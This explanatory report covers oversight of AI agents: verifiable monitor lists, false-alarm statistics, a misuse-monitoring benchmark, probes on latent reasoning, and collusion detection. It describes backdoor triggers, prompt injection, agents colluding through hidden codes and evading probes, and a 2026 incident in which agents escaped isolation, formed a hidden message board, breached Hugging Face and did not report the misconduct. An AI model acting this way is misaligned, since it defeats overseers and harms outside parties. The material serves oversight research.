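Cryptographers have worked out how to give the public some assurance about a list it cannot see. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, propose three checks for scanners like Apple's:

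1. Child-safety groups certify the list together. Each holds a share of a signing key, and a valid signature requires enough of them to take part, so one group cannot approve a list alone.
2. The provider proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is. A photographer could ask for this proof about a picture of a demonstration.
3. Anyone whose innocent content the scanner wrongly revealed eventually finds out, after a delay.

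Bartusek, Garg and their co-authors build the limit into the encryption. They point out in *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content* that Apple's cryptography restricted only the number of entries on the list, while the choice of entries depended on Apple's procedures and on audits. In their system, users' software can verify that named outside bodies authorised every entry, without learning what the entries are. Someone who wanted to add a political photograph would have to corrupt the provider and all of those bodies while the provider was generating the keys. The list is then fixed, and Bartusek and colleagues leave open how to add images that the authorities identify later. This is a weakness for detecting abuse images, because offenders keep producing new ones.

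Levy and Robinson suggest tying each comparison to the list's published fingerprint, so that a comparison with an altered list would simply fail.

With these methods, a user can establish that certain organisations approved the list, but not whether those organisations chose well or gave in to a government. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

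Scheffler and Mayer's survey *SoK* (2023) found 82 proposals for moderating encrypted content that required users to trust the provider about something. About half mentioned transparency, but only four gave a concrete way to achieve it. Designs that used trusted hardware usually mentioned attestation, but in all except one, only the provider could check the attestation report.

### The same checks on agent monitors

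Some of the things an agent monitor looks for can be listed, such as the fingerprints of stolen files or bank account numbers that criminals have used. The proofs should apply to these lists with little change.

For everything else, outside bodies could certify a package containing the monitor's weights, its instructions and the score at which it raises an alert. They would sign a fingerprint of the package, as they would for a list. This signature would provide less assurance than one on a list, because it would establish only which classifier is running, whereas a certified list fixes what the scanner is supposed to match.

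The proof that a picture is not on the list also has a rough equivalent. A trade union could submit a sample conversation about organising a strike, and the provider could prove that the certified monitor raised no alert on it. The proof would cover only that sample, so a conversation with different wording might still trigger the monitor.

A public log of versions, like the one that customers check in an attested session, would expose unannounced changes, and a bank could insist on testing each new version before use. The log would not show how much a change mattered, since one added word in the instructions could greatly widen the monitor's scope and a complete retraining might barely alter it. Providers might also be reluctant to publish the instructions because attackers would study them. The public might then see only fingerprints of the text and have to rely on auditors who had read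 it.

Auditors can compare versions of a monitor by running them on the same test conversations. If a new version flags one in a hundred harmless discussions of politics and the old one flagged one in ten thousand, something has gone wrong. But auditors find only the problems they think to test for, as Jain and colleagues' experiment shows.

Customers may have a better chance of noticing, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems let them look up the conversation behind each alert. A "cyberattack" alert on a conversation about a strike would look odd, but a customer would have to pick it out from all the accidental false alarms.

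### Limiting monitors by law

If a government openly orders a provider to expand what its monitor looks for, the log will record the new version and the auditors will confirm that it works as described. But only law or politics can prevent the change.

de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, considers what a legal limit might contain if a government made AI companies monitor their users. The software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic harm, such as attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Companies could not hand over conversations in bulk, and would have to delete what they collected after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. Police could not use the data for anything except preventing catastrophes, even if they came across another crime. Independent boards would watch for scope creep, and people whose data was misused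 could sue.

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of customers and transactions, is a partial precedent. De Mello Barreto explains that the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974 partly because the government needed legal process to get the records and because the Act covered specific kinds of transaction. Conversations with an AI model can be far more intimate than bank records, so courts may demand stronger safeguards. De Mello Barreto presents the list above as speculation and concedes that it may go further than necessary.

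The rule on police use would do the most to prevent scope creep, because officers who can't use evidence of tax fraud have little reason to search for it. But a later legislature could repeal the rule, and a court would need technical evidence to show what the software flagged. People also can't use a right to sue if they never learn that someone read their data.

Such a law would not cover a lot of wrongdoing. Price-fixing among three bearing suppliers would fall outside it, let alone a leaked quote. It would also have monitors look for the rarest events, where false alarms most heavily outnumber real ones.

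### Ten harmful sessions in ten million

Suppose a provider handles 10 million agent sessions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor detects 90 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Each day it produces 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones (0.001 × 9,999,990), so fewer than one alert in a thousand is correct.

If somebody takes ten minutes to examine each alert, a day's alerts take about 1,670 hours, which is a full day's work for more than 200 people. The errors would also make a second, hidden purpose hard to detect. If the monitor secretly reported 100 extra people a day, the total would rise by 1 percent, about as much as it would vary from day to day by chance.

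A second check with the same error rates removes nearly all the false alerts if its errors are independent of the first one's. It keeps 90 percent of the 9 true alerts, or about 8, and 0.1 percent of the 10,000 false ones, or 10. Nearly half the remaining alerts are then real, but the second check misses about one harmful session that the first one caught.

If a tenth of the first monitor's false alarms come from sessions that would mislead any reader, such as authorised security tests, the second check repeats all 1,000 of those mistakes and makes about 9 others.

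| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two checks with unrelated mistakes | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Two checks that share a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 8 | 1,009 | 0.8% |

A small overlap therefore removes most of the benefit, and monitors that read the same transcript will usually overlap. Buying the second monitor from another company may not help much. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) compared 24 monitors and found that the better ones agreed with each other more, and that combining different model families did not measurably improve detection.

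Giving the monitors different evidence is more promising. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a study of payment approvals, found that monitors reading the same document could be fooled together. In the study, requiring approval based on at least two separate sources was as safe as the best vote-counting rule but blocked only 0.9 percent of correct payments, compared with 7.4 percent.

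For the manufacturer, one monitor might read the purchasing agent's messages while another checks the order against a second source, the supplier's records. For a suspected cyberattack, the second source might be a signed authorisation for a security test. An outside overseer often has no second source. If the messages are encrypted and the agent reasons in activations, the overseer may have only the agent's actions to examine.

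### Waiting for several signals

Apple dealt with false matches by waiting for several matches before acting. It compared 100 million harmless photographs with the American list and got 3 false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million.

Even with a false-match rate of one in a million per photo, someone with 10,000 photos would have a 1 percent chance of at least one false match. If a single match were enough to flag someone, about 10 million out of a billion such people would be wrongly flagged. A threshold of 30 matches makes wrongful flags far rarer. A library of five million photos would produce 5 false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

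That calculation assumes that the matches are independent, meaning that one match doesn't make another more likely. Open Privacy, a research group, objected that outsiders knew almost nothing about Apple's test photos and that the hash might not treat all kinds of images alike. If it confused a certain type of picture with a listed one, somebody who took hundreds of that type could quickly pass 30 matches. The human reviewer would then have to catch the error.

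A provider could count alerts across an agent's sessions in the same way. Suppose the 10 million daily sessions come from 300,000 customers who each run about 1,000 a month. An honest customer would cause one false alarm a month on average, for a total of 300,000. If the provider examined only customers with ten or more alerts in a month, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag an honest customer about once every two and a half years. A thief who ran 20 harmful sessions in a month on one customer's account would cause about 18 alerts, well above the threshold.

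Real customers vary in size and in the work they do. A security firm's routine work resembles an attack. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of the firm's sessions, it triggers 50 false alerts a month, and the firm always exceeds the threshold. A company with a million sessions a month would have 1,000 false alerts even at the normal rate, and the thief's 18 would be hard to notice among them. The provider would have to compare each customer's alerts with that customer's own history, which requires keeping records for longer.

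Counting makes sense for repeated misuse but very little sense for harm that is complete after one session. Apple was looking for collections of abuse images, and someone who collects them is likely to have many. But an agent needs only one message to disclose the rival's $3.90 quote, and a threshold of ten would let it do so nine times before anyone looked.

### What a 2026 benchmark measured

The rates in the worked example are more favourable than published ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. In some, the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and in others an outsider had planted an instruction in something the agent read.

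Most of the monitors caught between 78 and 96 percent of the split-up tasks. The best caught over 99 percent of the cases with planted instructions. But at these detection rates, the monitors could raise false alarms on up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts, a hundred times the rate in the example. At 10 million sessions a day, that would mean up to a million false alerts a day.

A provider could make the monitors stricter about what they flag, but the benchmark is too small to show how much they would then miss. It has 583 harmless transcripts to compare with the split-up tasks, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would amount to about half a transcript. To be 95 percent confident that a monitor's rate was below 0.1 percent, testers would need roughly 3,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms.

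The results also varied with what the monitor judged. Monitors that rated the agent's own actions handled both kinds of misuse. Some that rated the whole conversation did well on split-up tasks, but their false alarm rate on planted instructions was at least 63 percent at every setting. A customer who saw only the score for split-up tasks would not know about those false alarms.

Timing was poor as well. Pramod and colleagues counted an alert as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. On split-up tasks, even the best monitor's alerts were timely only half the time, mostly because it raised the alarm too early. On most models, monitors that rated actions also wrongly flagged 28 to 48 percent of the cases in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have begun to do harm.

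The transcripts are synthetic and one AI model wrote most of the text, so the monitors could do better or worse on real traffic. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating their headline scores as evidence that the monitors are ready to block real users. The monitors that companies run may be more precise. OpenAI's Auto-review refused only about 1 percent of the requests it examined, so it wrongly refused at most that share. One percent would still be ten times the rate in the worked example, although Auto-review judges single actions instead of whole sessions.

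### Who finds the mistakes

Even a provider that can read its users' conversations has trouble correcting errors. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700, or about 3 percent. The low rate may mean that most of the bans were right or that the reviews were cursory, and it doesn't account for people who never appealed. In April 2026 a company lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Tom's Hardware reported that the company could appeal only through an online form, and that after Anthropic restored the accounts, the only apparent explanation was a false positive.

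When the provider's staff aren't allowed to read the text, the customer has to find the monitor's mistakes. In some ways the customer is better placed to do so, because its staff know whether they ordered a security test. Dividing the work also makes it manageable, since each of the 300,000 customers in the example would get only one false alert a month. But if the 270 true alerts a month were spread evenly across those customers, each would wait more than 90 years for one. Staff who had dismissed every alert for years would probably dismiss a true one too.

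If OpenAI restricts an account because of a false alert, the customer must either disclose confidential material in an appeal or accept a decision it believes is wrong.

A provider in this position loses track of its own error rate. The survey *SoK* recommends statistics that reveal totals without exposing anyone's individual data. Suppose three customers have had 4, 7 and 2 false alarms. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one customer adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. With secret numbers of 50, 12 and 31, they might send the provider 66, −12 and −41. Each number means nothing by itself, but the random parts cancel when the provider adds them up, leaving the true total of 13. The public could use the same method to check a provider's claims about its monitor.

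The total depends on customers reporting honestly. A customer that was directing its agent to break into a supplier's systems would report every alert as false. The method also counts only alerts, so it doesn't measure how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. A provider could estimate that number by running test sessions with known answers through the live monitor, provided that the tests resembled real misuse.

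People mentioned in a flagged conversation have even less chance to correct an error. If the manufacturer's monitor mistakes a warehouse worker's message for an attempted theft, the alert goes to the worker's employer. *SoK* found that technical research on moderating encrypted content includes very little on notice and appeal, and some designs have no way to tell users that the system has reported them. Scheffler and colleagues' delayed notice would partly fill that gap for the account holder. The worker has no account, so the employer would have to pass the notice on.

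## Can latent reasoning be read from a model's internal states?

A monitor can learn little from a transcript if the agent reasoned in its activations. Whoever runs the model can still record those activations, but working out what they mean is difficult. Researchers have three main tools for this: probes, which score one property; vocabulary projection, which gives a list of words; and decoders, which write sentences.

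### Three ways to read a vector

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations at a chosen layer and word, in the form of a vector, or list of numbers. It outputs a score for one property, such as whether the agent is about to leak a secret. To train a probe, researchers collect vectors from labelled examples and use a standard procedure to find a weight for each number in the vector.

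Suppose the purchasing agent's vectors have three numbers instead of thousands, and training has produced the weights 1.5, −2 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. For the vector (2, 0.2, 1), the weighted sum is

1.5 × 2 − 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 2.1

If the threshold is 0, the probe raises an alert. The vector (0.4, 0.9, 0.6) gives −1.9, so the probe raises no alert. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the sum, turns these scores into probabilities of 0.89 and 0.13. A threshold of 3 would produce fewer false alarms, but the probe would miss the first case. The probe would miss price-fixing at any threshold, unless the model's internal states during price-fixing happened to resemble those during leaking.

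Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe with a high AUROC may still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, needs no training. An ordinary model ends each step by comparing its final vector with a stored vector for every word in its vocabulary and outputs one of the closest matches. A Coconut-style model skips this comparison and feeds the vector back into itself, but an overseer can make the comparison anyway and get a ranked list of words.

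A decoder is a language model that takes a vector as input and writes text about it. The text can express relations that a list of words can't, such as 30 being 10 times 3. But the decoder will write fluently even when the vector doesn't contain the information in the text.

### Sums that show up in the vectors

The clearest successes are in school arithmetic. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and the related method CODI in two small models, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama. In one problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the task is to find how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus took her. When a Coconut model answered 70, projecting its successive vectors gave 30, then 40, then 70 as the top words.

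Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten words closest to each vector for a complete correct solution, with the steps in order. They found one for 65 to 93 percent of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24 to 36 percent of wrong ones. They found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8 percent of the time, so the length of the word lists alone doesn't explain the matches.

The search behind these figures could use numbers from the question. When it could not, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8 and 17 percent, because their vectors held the results of steps but rarely the numbers used in those steps.

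An overseer usually won't have a correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also guessed which step a vector contained and tested the guess by changing the question. If 30 stands for 10 × 3, giving Carmen four crosswords should change it to 40. When they required every step to pass three such tests, they recovered a full solution for 67 percent of the smaller Coconut model's correct answers. The rate was up to 49 percentage points lower for the larger Coconut model, though size made little difference with CODI.

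A vector that passes these tests tracks a step, but the model may not use that step to reach its answer. The models had also learned from worked solutions, one step at a time, so it isn't surprising that their vectors resemble such solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that projection may not work on models that acquire latent reasoning with less human text to imitate.

Other experiments have had similar results. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used probes and projection to find the intermediate value in CODI's vectors on two-step problems. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe's first guess at a word from the matching written step was right 38 percent of the time. That is far better than chance, but too low to support the paper's description of the vectors as "faithful, compressed encodings."

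On two sets of logic puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models nearly always gave the same answer when cut off before any latent reasoning as they did with it, so there was little to find in that reasoning. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports a similar result for models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, whose predictions changed by at most 1 percent when the researchers removed the latent vectors. Before drawing conclusions from the contents of an agent's latent vectors, an overseer should therefore check that removing them changes what the agent does.

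### Decoders trained alongside the model

A developer can also train a model to produce vectors that a decoder can read. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a decoder one latent vector at a time and trained it to write the matching step of a worked solution, such as 12 × 3 = 36. The training adjusted the model as well as the decoder, so the model learned to encode each step in a vector the decoder could read.

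They mainly wanted to improve performance. When they gave Coconut five latent vectors, training could collapse, with accuracy as low as 12.5 percent. The vectors became nearly identical and no longer encoded whether to add or multiply. With the decoder, Coconut's score on GPT-2 rose from 36.6 to 44.8 percent, slightly above the 42.7 percent for written reasoning. Wei and colleagues also improved on CODI by 3 points with a model of 8 billion parameters, much larger than those in most experiments on latent reasoning. In these cases, making the vectors more readable also improved the model's performance, so a developer wouldn't have to choose between readability and performance.

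A monitor could keep using the decoder, even though the finished model runs without it. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a variant that trains the model's own output layer to decode the steps, so it needs no separate decoder.

It is harder to establish that the decoder's words are true. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, James delivers 600 newspapers, 198 of them to District A, 209 to District C and the rest to District B. The user correctly suggested that District B gets 193, and the model agreed. According to the decoder, the model's latent steps included "1980-198=1710" and "1530/2=765". The model may have copied the user's number while its vectors contained nonsense, or the decoder may have misread the vectors, and we can't tell which from the decoded text. On commonsense questions, the decoder produced the same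 uninformative phrase, beginning with "People", for every vector.

### Catching a model that relied on a hint

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether monitors do worse when reasoning becomes latent. They compared four versions of the billion-parameter Llama: one that answered immediately, one that reasoned in words, and two trained to reason latently, one with CODI and one with SIM-CoT. Each version answered every question with and without a hint that contained the correct answer. If a model switched to the correct answer when given the hint, they counted it as relying on the hint. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on it.

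The models at first reacted differently to hints. Being given the correct answer even lowered CODI's score in mathematics from 55.5 to 30.7 percent. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further on a mixture of questions with and without hints, and saved a copy each time a model's reliance on hints grew by more than three percentage points. This let them compare models that relied on hints to a similar extent. By the end of training, every version got more than 93 percent of the hinted questions right, while scores without hints had hardly changed.

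The simplest monitor raised an alert whenever the answer matched the hint. Another was an off-the-shelf language model that judged the written reasoning. Other language models were trained for the task and read the visible text, the projected words or the decoder's output. The last monitor, a probe on the activations at the answer, performed most consistently. The table gives the probe's AUROC on questions from the same source as its training data and on questions from a new source.

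| Version of the model | Mathematics, same source | Mathematics, new source | Commonsense, same source | Commonsense, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the probe did almost as well on latent reasoning as on written reasoning. Written reasoning helped the monitors that read text, because the model wrote out a calculation contradicting its answer in 79 percent of the cases where it relied on the hint and 4 percent of the others. Monitors trained on the projected words did about as well as those trained on written reasoning, but the decoder's output added little.

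Commonsense questions were harder because a model can write plausible support for almost any option. Contradictions appeared in only 26 percent of the cases of reliance and 7 percent of the others. On questions from a new source, the probe for the SIM-CoT model did barely better than guessing. A company that tested a probe on negotiations over bearings couldn't assume it would work on negotiations over steel.

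These results are more encouraging for monitoring than for reading latent thoughts. The probe relied mostly on the answer itself, and it worked just as well on the model that did no reasoning. It could detect that the hint had influenced the answer, but not how. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted it to the reasoning vectors, it still detected some of the hint's influence, but its scores on commonsense questions were generally lower.

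The study covers one small base model, two latent methods and one fairly harmless behaviour, which the researchers had trained into the models.

### Planted and natural misbehaviour

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, looked for something closer to a hidden bad intention. Ramjee trained a Coconut-style GPT-2 on 10,000 short social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, and planted two triggers. One trigger in the input was meant to start immoral reasoning, and the other to let it affect the output. With both present, the model chose the immoral action 87.6 percent of the time. With only the reasoning trigger, it chose the moral action 91.7 percent of the time, nearly as often as with no trigger (94.2 percent).

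Ramjee trained probes on cases where the output revealed what the model was doing, comparing inputs with both triggers to inputs with only the output trigger. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish inputs with only the reasoning trigger from inputs with neither, even though the outputs looked alike. AUROC fell steadily from 0.951 at the first of six latent vectors to 0.651 at the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the model planned harm early and then suppressed it, and that monitors should concentrate on early vectors.

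The probe may simply have learned to recognise traces of the reasoning trigger, because only one group of inputs in each comparison contains it. Such traces could also fade from one vector to the next. Real misbehaviour would come without a trigger, so a probe that depended on one would miss it.

Probes can also predict properties that researchers did not plant in a model, such as whether its answer will be correct. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts this from the latent vectors, and reports that the signal becomes strong after a few steps. But mistakes are much easier to label than secret plans, so researchers can mark thousands of wrong answers automatically but have few labelled examples of spontaneous deception.

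### Explanations of a large model's activations

The newest decoders work on very large models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to bring the reconstruction closer to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

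On their scale, 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the text readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalising them for drifting too far from normal language.

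Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version had sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

In another test, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, turned it back into an activation and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

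The descriptions also contain false details. For example, if a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. If a description of the purchasing agent's activations mentioned a competitor's price of $3.70, the manufacturer would have a reason to check the next message for the $3.90 quote, but no proof that the agent meant to disclose it.

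Some claims, such as that a model privately suspects it is being tested, cannot be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked that descriptions of this suspicion were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and became less common when they made the tests more realistic.

The Claude models in these studies can write out their reasoning, so the results don't show that the method would work on the vectors of a large model trained to reason without words. Running the method on every vector would also take a lot of compute, since the describing model writes several sentences about each one.

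### Collusion between several agents

When agents secretly work together, an overseer has to compare the internal states of several of them. In the Oxford-led study *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) set up 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes on two options. In half the runs, some of the agents first met in a private channel to plan how to push the worse option without being noticed.

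A probe scores each agent, and a further calculation combines the scores. The simplest method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Suppose the agents of four bearing suppliers score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0. The difference is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9, which suggests that two agents differ from the other two. If all four scored 2 because the conversation had turned to a sensitive subject, the highest score would still look suspicious, but the difference would be zero.

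Rose and colleagues then tested the committee-trained detectors on blackjack. One agent counted cards and told a partner when to bet more, using a code the two had invented beforehand and hidden in table talk. For each of four open-weight models, the best way of combining the activations reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Given some examples, a version of Claude Sonnet that read the table talk caught 11 of the 20 collusive games. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

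The near-perfect figures come from 40 games per model and from choosing the best method after seeing the results. No method was best everywhere, so an operator wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. The detectors were less reliable on other instructed tasks, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. They also transferred only partly to other researchers' experiments in which agents colluded without instructions. In one of those experiments, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a better detector would be valuable.

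In November, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) raised a more basic problem. In the committee training data, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had received an instruction to collude, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 committee discussions that included agents who received the instruction and refused. A probe trained with the published method did not separate these refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with the refusers as honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but the second probe's AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages and recomputed the activations for the same public messages.

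They also found that scoring a discussion after the vote makes the task too easy, since a rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option gets 0.990. The table shows how many attempts each probe caught before the vote, at thresholds that gave false alarms on 1 percent of the other discussions.

| Probe | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' probe | 7% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |
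| Probe trained on agents that had the same instructions and made their own choice | 45% |

The probe that caught 86 percent mostly detected which agent had received the instruction. The one that caught 45 percent comes closer to detecting the decision to collude, but training it on more examples didn't help. Even with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a provider with 10 million sessions a day would get about 100,000 false alerts daily.

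Probes respond to more than instructions. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights without instructing them to collude. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its old threshold it also flagged at least 21 percent of the honest groups. Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mainly detect that an agent holds a collusive goal it hasn't refused. This would be useful to an overseer who can't see the agent's instructions or suspects that an outsider has tampered with them, but an overseer who can read the prompt would learn much of the same from it.

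Text and activations can each reveal collusion that the other misses. In 57 percent of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote, so the discussion gave a reader almost no evidence of collusion. But on another team's recordings of agents that colluded openly without instructions, the probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting program scored 0.89. In both teams' experiments the agents wrote messages to one another, so the results provide little evidence about agents that exchange activations directly.

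### Training against a probe

A developer whose probe keeps flagging a model might train the model until the alerts stop. That could remove the bad behaviour, or just move it to activations that the probe doesn't detect. Ferreira and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn to evade such probes. The Frontier Model Forum advises against training a chain of thought to look nice, and the same reasoning applies to training against probes. A developer could keep some probes out of training and use them only for testing.

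Mohsin and Rahman found that, even without such training, telling colluding agents to evade the monitor cut detection from 87 to 55 percent, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

Training a model together with a decoder, as Wei and colleagues did, carries less of this risk because it rewards the model for including a readable step and doesn't penalise it for bad steps. But it doesn't stop the model from keeping other information in the same vector, which has room for it.

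### Who can use these tools

All these methods need access to the model's activations, and vocabulary projection also needs its output layer. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet receives only text, so they can't use any of them. The provider can, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. If the manufacturer runs its purchasing agent on its own server, it can probe that agent but not the supplier's. If it rents the model, it has to trust the provider to run the probe, perhaps with a signed report from trusted hardware as evidence.

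Probes take little enough compute to run while a model is processing a request. A provider that has promised zero data retention could in principle compute a probe's score, then discard the activations along with the text. The score would still derive from the customer's private content, as OpenAI's alert categories do.

Collusion between companies is harder to detect because nobody has access to all the agents' activations. If three suppliers fix bearing prices through models from three providers, each provider can read the activations of only one agent. The simpler ways of combining scores need one number per agent, so each provider could send a score to an investigator without sharing any text. But the scores would have to be comparable across the three models, which nobody has yet shown to be possible. A supplier that ran its own open-weight model could also submit a false score.

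## Do agents stay on the channels that monitors watch?

In the collusion experiments, the researchers set up the agents' channels themselves, so they knew where to look, but other overseers may not. In the debate over phone scanning, Abelson and colleagues pointed out that offenders can escape a scanner in one messaging app by switching to another app. If agents do the same, watching one channel moves the conduct to a channel that nobody watches.

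Agents have been displaced from a channel only if they had reason to think someone was watching it and left for that reason. Finding them on an unexpected channel doesn't establish this, because they might have improvised it because they had no other or the old one had stopped working. Two incidents in 2026 provide some evidence, though neither was an experiment.

### The message board inside OpenAI

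In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got past both restrictions, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves or query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had restricted access to. OpenAI could also remove non-public information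 from their report.

Some critics thought these terms were too restrictive. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their conclusions. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction.

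About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note in a shared internal service asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff let the test continue.

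The agents' heavy use of the service made it crash on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had started a new board in the same service.

In August, Fortune (2026) described this as the agents persisting despite OpenAI's attempt to curtail the messages. Later reports make it a weaker example of displacement than that account suggests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that clearing the board was a side effect of the repair, and that the leaders handling the repair didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Wijk and colleagues add that the agent that started the main board in July had decided its task was impossible and wanted help, and didn't know other agents had begun a board about five hours earlier. It seems to have reinvented the idea, although OpenAI notes that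 this model had trained while the first board existed, so it may have kept a habit from that period after the messages were cleared.

The tasks that agents discussed also suggest that they used the board more for help than for secrecy. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47).

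OpenAI traces agents' unauthorised communication to training in which they collaborated through an official tool. Some then collaborated by other means when they didn't have the tool. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

### What the agents' reasoning revealed

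The transcripts are unusually good evidence about motive because they include the chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks, but very little about hiding from people. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing by reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

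Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so these findings may make the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was.

Even so, anyone reading the reasoning at the time would have seen plain statements of what was happening. OpenAI had monitors for this purpose but did not run them on these tests. To measure what the models could do, it had also turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

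OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the incident. It later ran Auto-review on some of the transcripts, and Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The new board's first message came about 60 hours before the first known disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data, so the team would have needed the alert within roughly 36 hours of that message.

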